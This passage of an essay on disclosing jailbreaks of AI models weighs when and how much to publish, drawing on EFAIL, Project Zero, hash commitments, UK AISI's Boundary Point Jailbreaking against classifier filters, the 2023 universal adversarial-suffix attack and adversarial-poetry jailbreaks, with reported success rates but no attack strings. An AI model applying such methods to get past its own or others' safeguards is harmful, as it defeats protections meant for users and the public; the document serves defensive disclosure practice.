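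The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, published a warning to go with the tweet. Mirimir copied its text to a mailing list in *Attention PGP Users* (2018). The EFF said that the paper would appear at 07:00 UTC on Tuesday and that it had agreed with the researchers to warn people first to reduce the short-term risk. It advised PGP users to disable or uninstall tools that decrypt e-mail automatically. Hackaday's *PGP Vulnerability Pre-Announced by Security Researcher* (2018) pointed out that readers that morning could be certain only that somebody on Twitter had said encrypted e-mail was broken.

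The embargo broke within hours. According to TechTarget, the teaser gave security researchers enough information to find a link to the paper. According to Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, somebody had described the flaw on a mailing list before the EFF's notice. Either way, the team had to release the paper on Monday, a day early.

Some experts had already read the paper but felt unable to discuss it. At 9:27 that morning Hansen (2018), in *Don't Panic*, wrote that he and two other developers of PGP software had seen it and weren't worried. Out of respect for its authors, he would say no more until it was published. So when public alarm was greatest, the people best placed to calm it had not explained why they weren't worried. Once the paper was public, Hansen argued that the problem lay in e-mail programs that ignored warnings, not in the PGP standard (Digital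 Guardian's *Critical email encryption flaws outlined*). jericho.blog's *Efail What a Disclosure Fail That Was* (2018) accepts that some users were at risk in some situations but says that the publicity before the details were released greatly overstated the finding.

Some of the criticism was unfair. *A Unified Timeline* shows that the team first contacted a vendor on 25 October 2017, about 200 days before publication, and wrote to GnuPG, the main free version of PGP, on 24 November. According to TechTarget, GnuPG's lead author, Werner Koch, at first said that nobody had contacted him, then found the correspondence in his old e-mail. To limit leaks, the team also sent at least some vendors a draft with the information about other products removed. But Koch said that when he saw one of those drafts in April, he couldn't tell which other developers needed help.

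At a conference in December 2018, Schinzel said he would in future give developers 90 days, because more than 200 had not helped, and would probably never again publish a warning before the details. People had misunderstood his intentions, and the warning had not worked.

Administrators who trusted Kaminsky in 2008 could install a patch and lose nothing, but people who trusted Schinzel about EFAIL in 2018 had to give up a tool that some of them relied on for their safety, hours before they could see why. Most jailbreaks are closer to EFAIL, because users of a hosted model can't patch it and can only stop using it or limit what it may do.

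### Forms of announcement, from least to most revealing

The invented tester who spent four months on a jailbreak of Model A could announce it in any of these ways:

| Form | Example | What defenders learn | What attackers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare notice | "We reported a jailbreak of Model A on 1 March." | That a problem may exist, and how long the developer has had to fix it | Very little, since they probably assume that every model has one |
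| Statement of effect | "It gets Model A to find serious flaws in office-network software." | Which uses of the model need extra protection | Which safeguard has failed, and what a successful attempt would give them |
| Demonstration with redacted output | A recording that hides the prompts and the dangerous parts of the answers | Some evidence that the claim is true | Traces of the method, such as the length of the conversation |
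| Summary of the method | A paragraph on the kind of trick involved | Enough to test their own systems and search their logs | Often enough to rebuild the attack |

Of the four, a statement of effect is usually the most useful to a company that has built a service on Model A. If the jailbreak helps only with hacking, a company whose assistant has access to internal systems should act, while a recipe website can wait. The researcher should describe the effect in broad terms, such as "several kinds of flaw in office-network software". This is specific enough for defenders, and naming the vulnerable programs would mainly help attackers.

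Demonstrations of a jailbreak are less convincing than they look. For example, when Pliny posted screenshots from Fable 5, readers could not tell which model had written the answers. A researcher can do better by asking an outside expert to choose a harmless question that the model normally refuses, then running the jailbreak on the expert's account. This rules out a prepared answer or a different model. But the attack string will be in the expert's chat history, so the researcher has to choose someone they trust with it.

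Researchers should publish a summary of a jailbreak method only after the fix, because it is riskier than a summary of a software flaw. Google Project Zero argues that turning one of its published reports into a practical attack takes substantial further work, because each report usually covers only one of the several flaws the attack needs. But a jailbreak is a piece of text, and someone who knows the idea may need only an evening and an ordinary account to write a working version.

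### Project Zero's bare notices

Google Project Zero's policy of announcing each flaw within about a week of reporting it is the best working model of a bare notice. For example, a row in the public table on its *Reporting Transparency* page might show that the team reported a flaw in Cisco's openh264 on 8 October 2026 and that the deadline expires on 6 January 2027. If the deadline passes without a fix, the row moves to a separate list of overdue flaws.

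Willis explains that the policy is for companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chip maker may have a repair ready for months before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on, and those phone makers can learn from a notice that they should ask for it. He accepts that the notices may bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no such customers, who alone can fix their own flaws. His reasoning applies well to open-weight models, which other companies download and run themselves. It applies less strongly to a hosted model, since the developer's fix reaches everybody at once, but companies that build services on the model can still use the warning while they wait for the fix.

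Schneier on Security supports the pressure the policy puts on vendors but warns that people may panic if a notice doesn't say how severe the flaw is. It also points out that Google is not neutral, since it competes with some of the companies it names. The table shows that on 3 November 2026 about three-quarters of the open notices concerned Apple, but five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so the team was not sparing its employer.

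Willis says the notices contain nothing that would materially help anyone discover a flaw. That is true of a single notice, but several together can help an attacker. More than half of the notices open on 3 November concerned Apple's image codecs, the code that reads picture files, so an attacker could reasonably conclude that this code is a good place to look. A researcher who plans several notices about one model's safeguards should consider publishing a single notice that gives the total number of attacks.

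There is little evidence yet on whether the policy speeds up repairs. One of its aims was to track how long fixes take to reach users, but 46 of the 57 closed reports on the team's 2026 list had no known date for when the first user's device was protected.

### Claiming credit with a hash

A researcher can prove possession of a finding without revealing any of it by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the file or make two different files with the same fingerprint. For a jailbreak, the steps are:

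1. Write the full account in one file, including the attack string, the model versions, the test results and the authors' names.
2. Add a salt, which is a long string of random characters, to the file.
3. Run the file through a standard hash function such as SHA-256, which produces 64 characters.
4. Post those characters and the name of the function somewhere that records the date independently, such as a public mailing list. Keep exact copies of the file in several safe places.
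5. On publication day, release the file with the salt still in it. Anyone can run the same function and compare the result with the original post.

In symbols, the researcher publishes *h* = *H*(*s* + *d*), where *H* is the hash function, *d* is the document, *s* is the salt and the plus sign means joining the two. The researcher later reveals *s* and *d* so that readers can compute *h* themselves.

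The salt protects documents whose contents somebody could guess. If a file contained only the model's name and a one-line trick, an attacker could hash a million likely versions and look for a match. Adding a salt of 256 random bits makes this search infeasible, because the attacker would also have to guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

A matching hash shows that the file existed by the date of the post and has not changed since. It does not show that the file's contents are true, that the jailbreak worked, or that the person who posted the hash discovered it. A dishonest researcher could also post hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the one that proved right. Readers should therefore ask how many hashes the researcher has posted and whether all of the hashed files will be revealed.

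Anthropic used this method in April 2026 for software flaws that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they could not describe most of the flaws because over 99% had no patch yet. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify, and published 15 hashes of reports and exploits for targets that included web browsers and a smartphone's lock screen. They noted that a hash proves nothing about a file's contents, and that the files could be empty. They don't mention a salt, but a long report or program is much harder to guess from its hash than a one-line trick.

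Anthropic made two slightly different promises about revealing the files. Carlini and colleagues committed to revealing them within 135 days of reporting each flaw. In its main announcement of the model, Anthropic said it would reveal the specifics after a fix was in place. If a vendor has not fixed a flaw by day 135, Anthropic can't keep both promises. A researcher who publishes a hash should say in advance what they will do if the deadline arrives before a fix.

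The company has since built a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, an entry at first shows only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw, the entry also shows its severity, and the name of the affected project appears when the disclosure period ends. Project Zero instead names the product at once and leaves out the severity. Anthropic never removes a hash, even after withdrawing a finding, so it can't quietly delete its mistakes. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before its details are public, the entry never shows what the finding was, and outsiders can't tell whether it was false or a duplicate.

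The ledger's dates are less reliable than its hashes. Anthropic warns that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash. Anyone who needs to prove a date should rely on an independent copy of the page, and a jailbreak researcher should post the hash somewhere they don't control.

Each document in the ledger contains a second hash, of the code that demonstrates the flaw, in place of the code itself. Anthropic can therefore publish the whole document for checking and keep the code private. A jailbreak researcher can usefully copy this method by hashing the attack string with its own salt and putting that hash in the main file. If the file contains the attack string itself, a researcher who later decides to withhold the string will have to cut it, and the file will no longer match its published hash.

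### Recent announcements of AI attacks

Few attacks on AI models from 2025 and 2026 have a documented announcement that came before a paper. The clearest example is Xander Davies's release-day comment on Fable 5, which stated a result without describing the method. The comment probably gave attackers little help, but readers could not tell how close the "substantial progress" it reported was to a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper instead reported privately first, then published his results together with his redacted account.

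So researchers have to rely mainly on software cases, which differ from jailbreaks in two ways. Millions of people can try to jailbreak a chatbot, but few could have tested a theory about the DNS flaw, so a hint about a jailbreak may lead to rediscovery in fewer than 13 days. But a developer can sometimes block a technique on a hosted model within weeks, in which case the paper can follow the announcement much sooner.

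### A model announcement

Before announcing anything, researchers should check the developer's rules. Anthropic, for example, wants them to get its written confirmation before publishing even a bare notice, so they should ask for permission in their first report. They should also give the developer about a week to reproduce the jailbreak, since reporting a successful reproduction makes the announcement more credible.

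The tester with the jailbreak of Model A, who has since found that it also works on Model B, might publish this:

> **Jailbreak of Model A and Model B: notice of 8 March 2027**
>
> On 1 March we reported a jailbreak to the developers of Model A (version 4.2) and Model B (version 7). It gets both models to find serious flaws in office-network software, which their safeguards should prevent. It worked in 27 of 50 attempts on Model A and 11 of 50 on Model B. We have not tested it on requests about biological or chemical weapons. Model A's developer has reproduced the result and is working on a fix. Model B's developer has not replied. We know of no misuse, but we cannot see either company's logs. Most users do not need to do anything, but companies that let either model operate their internal systems should limit its access until the developer confirms a fix. We will publish our results on 30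 May even if the jailbreak still works, but in that case we will leave out the method. Before that date we will not comment on guesses about how it works. The SHA-256 hash of our full account is below. One of us has done paid work for a competitor of both companies.

The notice gives the number of attempts because "we broke Model A" could mean one success in a thousand. It also lists what the tester did not test, so that readers don't mistake a cyber jailbreak for a universal one. The promise for 30 May covers the results but not the method, so the tester can keep it even if a developer is slow.

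The advice to users matters most. If the researcher can't think of anything users should do differently, the announcement has little value as a warning, and a bare notice is enough to secure credit and put pressure on the developer.

### When the promised date slips

A researcher should have a nearly complete draft, and every approval it needs, before announcing a publication date. Waiting until then is the easiest way to avoid missing the date. EFAIL's publication moved from April to May without causing public confusion because the team had given the April date only in private.

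If the date slips anyway, the researcher should:

- update the original notice on or before the promised day, leaving the old date visible
- give the reason, such as a developer's request, an error that a reviewer found or a court order, or say that they are not free to give it
- test the jailbreak again and report whether it still works
- set a new date, and promise to publish at least a short account of the results on that day if the paper still isn't ready

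The researcher should not offer another hint to make up for the delay. A second clue about the method doesn't help users, and attackers can combine it with the first. If a mistake that undermines the finding caused the delay, the researcher should withdraw the claim everywhere they announced it. Anthropic's ledger is a good example because its withdrawn entries stay on the page.

A leak can also bring the publication date forward. The EFAIL team had finished its paper when the embargo broke, but had to release it in a rush. A researcher who has announced a jailbreak should prepare a short statement that confirms the effect, gives advice to users and leaves out the method. If only a guess about the attack is circulating, the researcher should keep to the original date, as Kaminsky did with his talk.

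### Describing a claim while the paper is pending

An accurate report of the invented case would say that two researchers claim to have found a way past Model A's cyber safeguards, that its developer has reproduced the result, and that the researchers plan to publish on 30 May. "Researchers break Model A's safeguards" would be the wrong headline. If the developer had not reproduced the result, the report should say that nobody outside the team has confirmed the claim.

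Careful attribution is hard to keep up throughout an article. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* attributes to Anthropic the claim that the model can outdo almost all humans at finding and exploiting flaws. It also notes that the company has disclosed only a fraction of what it says it found, and it mentions independent evaluations. But between these statements it reports as fact that the model found critical faults in every widely used operating system and browser. That claim also came from Anthropic, and outsiders could check only part of it.

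Journalists sometimes see a paper before the experts do. According to *A Unified Timeline*, Hansen said a journalist had told him the EFAIL embargo allowed reporters, but not other researchers, to see the paper. A reporter who gets a copy on such terms should ask for permission to show it to at least one specialist who didn't work on it, and should tell readers if the authors refuse. The reporter should also ask how many attempts the researchers made, which versions they tested, whether weaker models give the same answers, and who profits from the claim.

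People who have to act before the paper appears can require more evidence for more disruptive precautions. Limiting a chatbot's access to internal systems for a few weeks causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so a credible statement of the attack's effect is enough to justify it. Withdrawing a model from all its users is much more disruptive, so whoever orders it should first have an independent expert examine the unpublished evidence. When the paper comes out, news outlets should link to it from their original stories and correct any claims from the announcement that turned out to be wrong.

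## Deciding how much of the method to publish

After deciding when to publish, a researcher has to decide what to publish. An attack paper can contain the finding that a model's safeguards fail, the general idea behind the attack, the full algorithm (every step for producing attack strings), the code that runs it, the attack strings themselves and the model's harmful outputs. Researchers can release some of these without the others. But a handwritten jailbreak often has no algorithm or code, so the attack string is the whole method.

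| Part | What it gives defenders | What it gives other researchers | What it gives attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Knowledge of which safeguard fails and which uses to restrict | A claim to test | A hint about which model to try |
| General idea | A weakness to look for in their own systems | A starting point for new attacks and defences | A head start, and sometimes the whole attack |
| Full algorithm | Enough to rebuild the attack and test a fix | Enough to judge whether the method explains the results | Enough to rebuild the attack, with some skill |
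| Code | A quick way to test their systems | A way to repeat the experiment exactly | A supply of new attack strings for little effort |
| Attack strings | An immediate test of whether their model is vulnerable | A way to confirm the result while the strings still work | A working attack that needs no skill |
| Harmful outputs | Little beyond proof of severity | A way to check the grading | The dangerous information itself |

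Harmful outputs are the easiest part to leave out. If a researcher prints a bakery's secret cake recipe to prove that an assistant leaked it, thieves can get it without the jailbreak. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (2026), which describes an attack on coding assistants, gives only sanitized examples and omits harmful outputs and exact prompts.

It is harder to say whether code or attack strings are more dangerous, but the strings probably are on the day of publication, and the code probably is in the months that follow. The release plan in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) gives anyone the code and the trained models but withholds a collection of attack prompts, because using the prompts takes no skill or computing power. That is a good reason to withhold them, but a developer can block a published string, whereas people with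 the code can keep generating new ones.

Even the finding can help attackers if it compares models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They published an overall grade for each model but not its results on particular subjects, such as weapons. Their immediate reason was that the measurements were too imprecise, but they also considered the worst harm each result could realistically cause. For weapons of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the combined result for all models. For child sexual exploitation, they expect to publish results for each model in future, because child-safety experts told them this would help the organisations that respond to such abuse.

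### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have got the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. Defenders gain a lot if the knowledge is new to them, a good fix exists and the fix can easily reach everyone.

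Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a vendor can write a patch in weeks and send it out over the internet. A weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003 did not meet them. He acknowledged that the only simple and fully effective remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research does less for security than publishing software flaws, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

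They wrote this before chatbots were widely used, and were not discussing jailbreaks. A jailbreak of a hosted model is more like a software flaw than a flaw in a master-key lock, because the developer can protect every user at once. The lock is a closer comparison for open-weight models, since the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what is released. A new idea mainly helps experts, while code mainly helps people with less skill, since experts can write their own code from the paper.

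AI systems that write code have made this difference smaller. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents turn 30 published attacks into working programs, which took about 28 minutes each on average. The rebuilt attacks' success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks but had only the paper for the other eight. Withholding only the code may therefore delay an attacker with similar tools by no more than an hour or so. But nothing suggests that these papers were written to be hard to copy, so the experiment does not show that agents can supply steps that a researcher has deliberately left out.

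Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that a paper adds little to what is already public. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. This matters for attack papers because a hundred of them could each add very little risk but together give attackers a large collection of methods. However, a researcher who holds back while everyone else publishes may lose credit and protect very few people.

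### How UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an account of an automated attack of the same name (BPJ) that finds universal jailbreaks. AISI used BPJ against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the filter that checks what users send to OpenAI's GPT-5. It then scored answers to a set of harmful biology questions by how much of the specific technical detail the questions called for they contained. The paper reports that the average score rose from zero to 68% for Anthropic's system, with some extra prompting, and from zero to about 76% for OpenAI's.

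AISI told Anthropic and OpenAI about the BPJ attack at least six weeks before publication. Both companies replicated it with AISI's help and were working on defences when the paper came out (*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026)). They also confirmed part of the claim. Anthropic said it knew of no earlier fully automated attack that had beaten its filters under these conditions, and that BPJ would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI confirmed it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten its filter without starting from a human's work.

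AISI withheld the code, the attack strings that worked on the companies' systems and significant details of the algorithm. But it printed one example string, which the attack had found against a simple test filter. Other researchers can copy this approach, which shows readers what a result looks like without giving them anything that works on a real product.

Before publishing, UK AISI also checked whether it had withheld enough. It watched experienced research engineers try to implement the algorithm from the public version of the paper, and concluded that attacking a real system would still take substantial research and development. This is much better than guessing, since people who already know how an attack works are bad judges of what a stranger could reconstruct. But AISI does not say how many engineers took part, how long they had, how far they got or whether they used AI agents.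 It also reports that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce BPJ, even with AISI's help.

Such a check can also go out of date. Even if good engineers could not reproduce the attack from the paper in February, coding agents may be able to by the following winter, and AISI cannot withdraw the paper. Anyone who repeats the check should include the best coding agents available, prevent the draft from leaking, and leave a wide safety margin.

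### Testing AISI's three reasons

AISI argues that BPJ exploits fundamental properties of filter-based defences, so a developer cannot fix it by patching a single flaw, and that defenders well beyond the two companies need to know about it. Under Shevlane and Dafoe's test, the lack of a patch is partly a reason for caution, since the attack stays useful to attackers for longer. AISI's argument still holds because defenders can monitor for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each request separately. AISI mentions notifying only the companies whose systems it tested, so other companies with similar filters may first have heard of the problem from the paper.

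AISI also says that the core idea is natural enough that sophisticated attackers are probably already exploring something similar. It offers no direct evidence, though it cites a related attack on another kind of AI system that other researchers published in 2018. Yet AISI also says that BPJ took months to develop and that neither company knew of an earlier automated attack that had done the same. These statements can be consistent with its claim if the idea is obvious but hard to make work. In that case, the paper gives little to the best attackers, who already have the idea, or to the weakest, who cannot use it. But it could help a capable group that had not thought of the idea, and AISI's argument does not cover that group.

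The best of the three reasons is that the research points to a specific improvement in defence, the monitoring across many requests. Publishing the results made this advice more credible. AISI could have given it in a one-page warning without describing the algorithm, but companies would have had less reason to pay for new monitoring because of a warning they could not examine. Publication also seems to have added only a little risk, at least for services that ban accounts which repeatedly set off the filters. Developing the attacks took about 660,000 requests for Anthropic's system and 800,000 for OpenAI's, and many of them set off the filters. The companies had agreed not to ban AISI's accounts, but they would probably have shut down an ordinary account.

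These reasons justify publishing the finding, the advice and enough of the idea to make both believable, which is roughly what AISI did. A company can set up monitoring without the strings or the code, so these reasons would not justify releasing them.

### Full release in 2023

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published an automated attack in full, including the code and some working strings, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They had developed it on open-weight models and found that the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. They told the companies before publication and expected some of the strings to stop working after a time. At least one still worked on ChatGPT on release day, when Willison tested it for *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Publishing the strings let an outsider confirm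 the claim within hours without asking permission, but an attacker could have used the same string just as easily.

Zou and colleagues gave reasons much like AISI's. They said that the techniques were simple, that similar ones were already in the literature and that any dedicated team would eventually find them. They also pointed out that handwritten jailbreaks were already widely available, so releasing their own attack would do relatively little extra harm "for the time being". They expected the risks to grow as people started to use language models to take actions, not just to write text.

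That was a reasonable judgement in 2023, when a jailbroken chatbot could offer little that a determined reader would not find elsewhere. But by June 2026 the US government considered Fable 5's hacking abilities serious enough to restrict the model, and developers were paying tens of thousands of dollars for biological jailbreaks. Working jailbreaks of the best-protected systems are also harder to find. According to UK AISI, before BPJ people had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's filters and had fully succeeded only once. Publishing a new attack on such a system therefore gives attackers something they cannot easily get elsewhere.

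The 2023 release has also had lasting benefits. It included AdvBench, a set of harmful requests for testing models, which Fang and colleagues still used in 2026 to compare all 30 of their rebuilt attacks. But AdvBench contains no attack strings. Researchers can often release their test requests, or a harmless selection of them, and keep the attack private.

### Adversarial poetry and the limits of redaction

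*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, November 2025), by contrast, includes only one example prompt, a sanitized one that asks for a cake recipe. The researchers tested 25 models from nine companies. Their 20 handwritten prompts got unsafe answers 62% of the time on average, and prompts from an automated version of the method did so about 43% of the time.

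The attack's name reveals its general idea, so the redaction hid only the exact wording. Futurism's *Under Wraps* reports that Matteo Prandi, one of the researchers, called the poems too dangerous to release but also described them as something "that almost everybody can do". If almost anyone can write one, keeping these 20 private does little to stop attackers. The idea spread without them, and by December another paper, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), had taken it up in Portuguese.

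A better argument for the redaction is that each poem was a request for help with something harmful, often weapons or hacking, and a finished prompt saves an attacker some work. The team could have addressed this concern by releasing only the poems about less dangerous subjects.

Schneier, in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, disagreed with the decision and said the researchers should release their data. Bisconti and colleagues' figures support his view. In the abstract, they say the automated version raised success rates to as much as 18 times those of the original prompts, but in the introduction they say three times. The two numbers may measure different things, but readers cannot check this without the data.

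It was also unclear whether developers had fixed the problem. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reports that the team contacted all the companies before publishing, and that according to Bisconti only Anthropic replied. The researchers therefore published an idea that was easy to copy and may still have worked on most of the models, while withholding the material that would have let others check their results. If an attack's general idea is enough to reproduce it, redacting the examples makes little difference, so the researcher has to decide whether to publish the idea at all.

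Publishing the details of an attack is much easier to defend after the vulnerability has been fixed. For example, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) described a way to obtain models' hidden reasoning text after the method had stopped working for the researchers.

### The case for full release

If researchers publish everything, anyone can check the claim. In a jailbreak paper, the AI judge may count useless answers as harmful, the researchers may report only their best run, or the attack may work on one version of a model and not on the next. Other researchers can find such mistakes much faster if they have the code and the attack strings.

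Full release also reaches defenders whom the researcher would not have thought to contact. A hospital that has built an assistant on an open-weight model can run the code to test whether its own filters stop the attack. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) gives this reason for releasing a database of attack features and prompt templates, which it calls essential for defenders. But when the researchers submitted that paper, they were still disclosing the attack to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. Their release could therefore have given attackers the templates before all four companies had a fix.

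Developers also find it harder to play down an attack that anyone can run. When Anthropic said in June that the Amazon technique exposed nothing new, almost nobody outside the dispute could check this. If Amazon's researchers had published the technique, hundreds of security experts could have run it on Fable 5 and weaker models and compared the results. This is the best argument for full release, because a developer that controls access to the evidence can influence what the public believes about its product.

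### The case for withholding

However, many systems stay vulnerable after the first developers have acted. Owners of open-weight models may never install a safer version, and some developers do not answer reports. A company that sells access to another company's model may also be slower to fix it. For example, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found one hosting service still vulnerable to the hidden-reasoning flaw in September, a month after the earlier paper reported that the attack no longer worked for its authors.

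A published jailbreak is also easy to copy, because an attacker only has to paste the string into a chat window. Defenders usually have more to do in the days after a full release. They have to test the jailbreak, design a fix, make sure the fix does not block harmless requests, and deploy it.

Publication is also permanent, so Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible. Researchers can release withheld details later, but they cannot take back what they have published.

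Maple and colleagues also argue that developers can train their models on published attack prompts and then score well on those prompts without making the models any safer against other attacks. A private test set stays useful for longer. This argument applies even if no attacker reads the paper, and it is a good reason to withhold part of a benchmark. It is a weaker reason to withhold a single attack, because blocking the published version is at least a start.

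Whether to publish the full method depends on the attack. Full release is better when the harmful output is trivial or all the affected systems have been protected, because little danger remains and it is just as useful for others to be able to check the work. If a jailbreak unlocks serious help with weapons and still works on any system, full release is too dangerous, and researchers need other ways to let people check the claim.

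### Checking a result without publishing the method

The usual objection to withholding parts of a method is that science depends on other people being able to repeat an experiment. Three replies each answer only part of this objection.

One option is to have the developer check whether the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI both reproduced BPJ, and their confirmation is convincing because admitting that the attack worked was against their interests. A developer's denial is much weaker evidence, since the developer may have tried only briefly or tested a newer version of the model. Maple and colleagues want checks to rely on preserved evidence and independent review, not on the developer's word alone.

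Another is to give vetted researchers access to the withheld material. Practice varies widely:

- Maple and colleagues keep the attacks, the answers and the scoring records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. So far a member organisation of MLCommons has reviewed how they implemented the attacks.
- *ADVERSA* (2026) directs researchers who want the full material to its author.
- Under the plan in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), only the affected developers receive the database of successful prompts.
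- Barton-Cooper considers requests from affected developers and government institutes for his unredacted account.

A member organisation is not fully independent of the body it belongs to. A lone author cannot easily verify who is requesting the material. Giving it only to developers limits leaks but leaves outsiders dependent on the developers. Vetting can also favour researchers at famous institutions over equally careful but lesser-known ones.

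Reviewers may not need the full material if they get a demonstration on their own account, like the one suggested for announcements, and grade the answers themselves. If they do need a copy of the attack, a short written agreement can forbid them to share it and set a deadline for deleting it. The agreement should leave them free to publish their verdict, even a negative one, since otherwise it creates the same problem as a developer's restrictive NDA.

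The review should take place before the developer fixes the jailbreak, because afterwards reviewers can read the method and the records but cannot see the attack work on the hosted model. A researcher with a 90-day embargo could arrange the review for the first month.

The third reply is to release the method later. Readers eventually get the full account, and if the researcher published a hash of it at the start, they can confirm that nobody has changed it. But a postponed release can easily never happen, so the researcher should name a condition for release, such as a fix by every affected developer, and a date on which they will report whether it has been met. Late release is less useful for attacks like BPJ, because the systems that rely on filters may never all be safe.

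Release policies can also vary by target. *EchoCoT* (2026), which describes another way to extract hidden reasoning, promises all the material for open-source models but withholds the prompts tailored to commercial ones. This makes sense for that attack, because anyone who runs an open model can usually read its reasoning anyway. For a jailbreak, the opposite policy could make more sense, since a commercial developer can repair its model but nobody can repair every copy of an open one.

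### Matching the release to the danger that remains

Researchers should say in the paper what they have withheld and why. Many researchers in a neighbouring field, the study of AI agents that carry out hacking, do not. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers on such agents. The code was public for 39% of the papers, and in 7% the researchers said they had withheld or restricted it for security reasons. In another 43% they did not say whether it was available, so readers cannot tell whether they had considered the danger or just hadn't uploaded the code.

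A researcher can start from the following defaults and depart from them for a stated reason.

| Situation | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The output is harmless or easy to get elsewhere, and the method unlocks nothing worse | Everything | Nothing |
| Every affected developer has blocked the attack and close variations | The finding, the idea and the algorithm, and the code if it no longer produces working attacks | Harmful outputs |
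| Some affected systems are still vulnerable | The finding and the test results | Anything that would help somebody attack those systems |
| Nobody can patch the flaw, but another defence works | The finding, the defence and an outline of the idea | Key details, code, attack strings and harmful outputs |
| No defence works, and the output gives real help with weapons | At most a broad statement of the finding | Everything else, except from affected developers and the relevant government bodies |

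The second row needs the most care, because a researcher can easily mistake a blocked string for a blocked method. A quick test is to run the code against the repaired model. If it produces a new string that works, the attack belongs in the third row. Each extra part a researcher publishes can also raise the attack's discoverability score on Anthropic's CJS scale, so it makes sense to score the planned release as well as the jailbreak.

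Suppose that by 30 May the developer of Model A has blocked the tester's jailbreak, but the developer of Model B has still not replied. The tester should publish the results for both models, the dates of the reports, and the verdict of an outside expert who has seen the jailbreak succeed, but withhold the method until Model B is fixed. Publishing the method and naming only Model A would not protect Model B, because readers would try the method on every model they could find.

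## Preprints, conference rules and updates after publication

A researcher and a developer can agree on a publication date, but they don't control the places where the paper will appear. Attack papers usually come out first on arXiv, a free online archive with its own moderators and announcement schedule. Many then go to a conference that sets its deadlines months ahead.

### Getting a preprint onto arXiv

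According to *Availability of submissions*, arXiv announces new papers at 8 p.m. US Eastern time from Sunday to Thursday. The tester who promised results on 30 May 2027, a Sunday, would have to submit between 2 p.m. on Thursday and 2 p.m. on Friday for the paper to appear on Sunday evening. By then it is already Monday in Europe, so a promised date should include a time zone. Authors can't get the paper's identifier before it is announced, so a press release written in advance can't include the link.

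Software and volunteer moderators check submissions before each announcement. The moderators do not review the science, but they may decline a paper that lacks original research or misrepresents its data. The published grounds for declining a paper are not exhaustive, but none concerns dangerous information, so it is risky to rely on moderators to notice an attack string left in an appendix.

These checks can put a paper "on hold". *Submission Status* warns that a hold may last several days and that authors who delete and resubmit the paper will wait longer. Authors need to act only if an e-mail asks them to fix something. An older help page, *Why is my submission on Hold?*, says that most holds end within 48 hours, and its list of causes includes ordinary problems such as broken references or line numbers.

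Submitting a week early to allow for a hold could break the embargo, because a paper that passes arXiv's checks appears at the next announcement. Authors can upload the files early but leave the submission incomplete, which arXiv permits for 14 days after the last change. If a hold delays the paper, they can post the same PDF on their own website on the promised day and tell the developers where it is.

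If the moderators decline the paper, the authors can appeal through arXiv's support portal. *Appealing a moderation decision* says that staff will return a recently declined paper to "on hold" if possible, but that appeals may take some time. In some cases arXiv wants a conventional journal to accept the paper first, which could take months.

Authors should check their files carefully before submitting, because arXiv removes an announced paper only if the submitter had no legal right to license it. Posting a redacted second version leaves the first available. Readers can usually download the source files too, including any comments the authors forgot to delete.

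### What the main conferences require

IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, has the clearest rule on telling developers about vulnerabilities. It strongly recommends that authors report a vulnerability before submitting a paper, and requires them to do so by the rebuttal deadline, when they answer reviewers' questions. The chairs allow more time only in exceptional cases. Reviewers may reject a paper because its authors have not told the developer.

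NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, asks authors to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. Neither USENIX nor ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* sets a date for telling developers, though both expect authors to consider the harm their research could do. The author instructions for ICML and ICLR, the two other large machine-learning conferences, contain no specific rule on disclosure.

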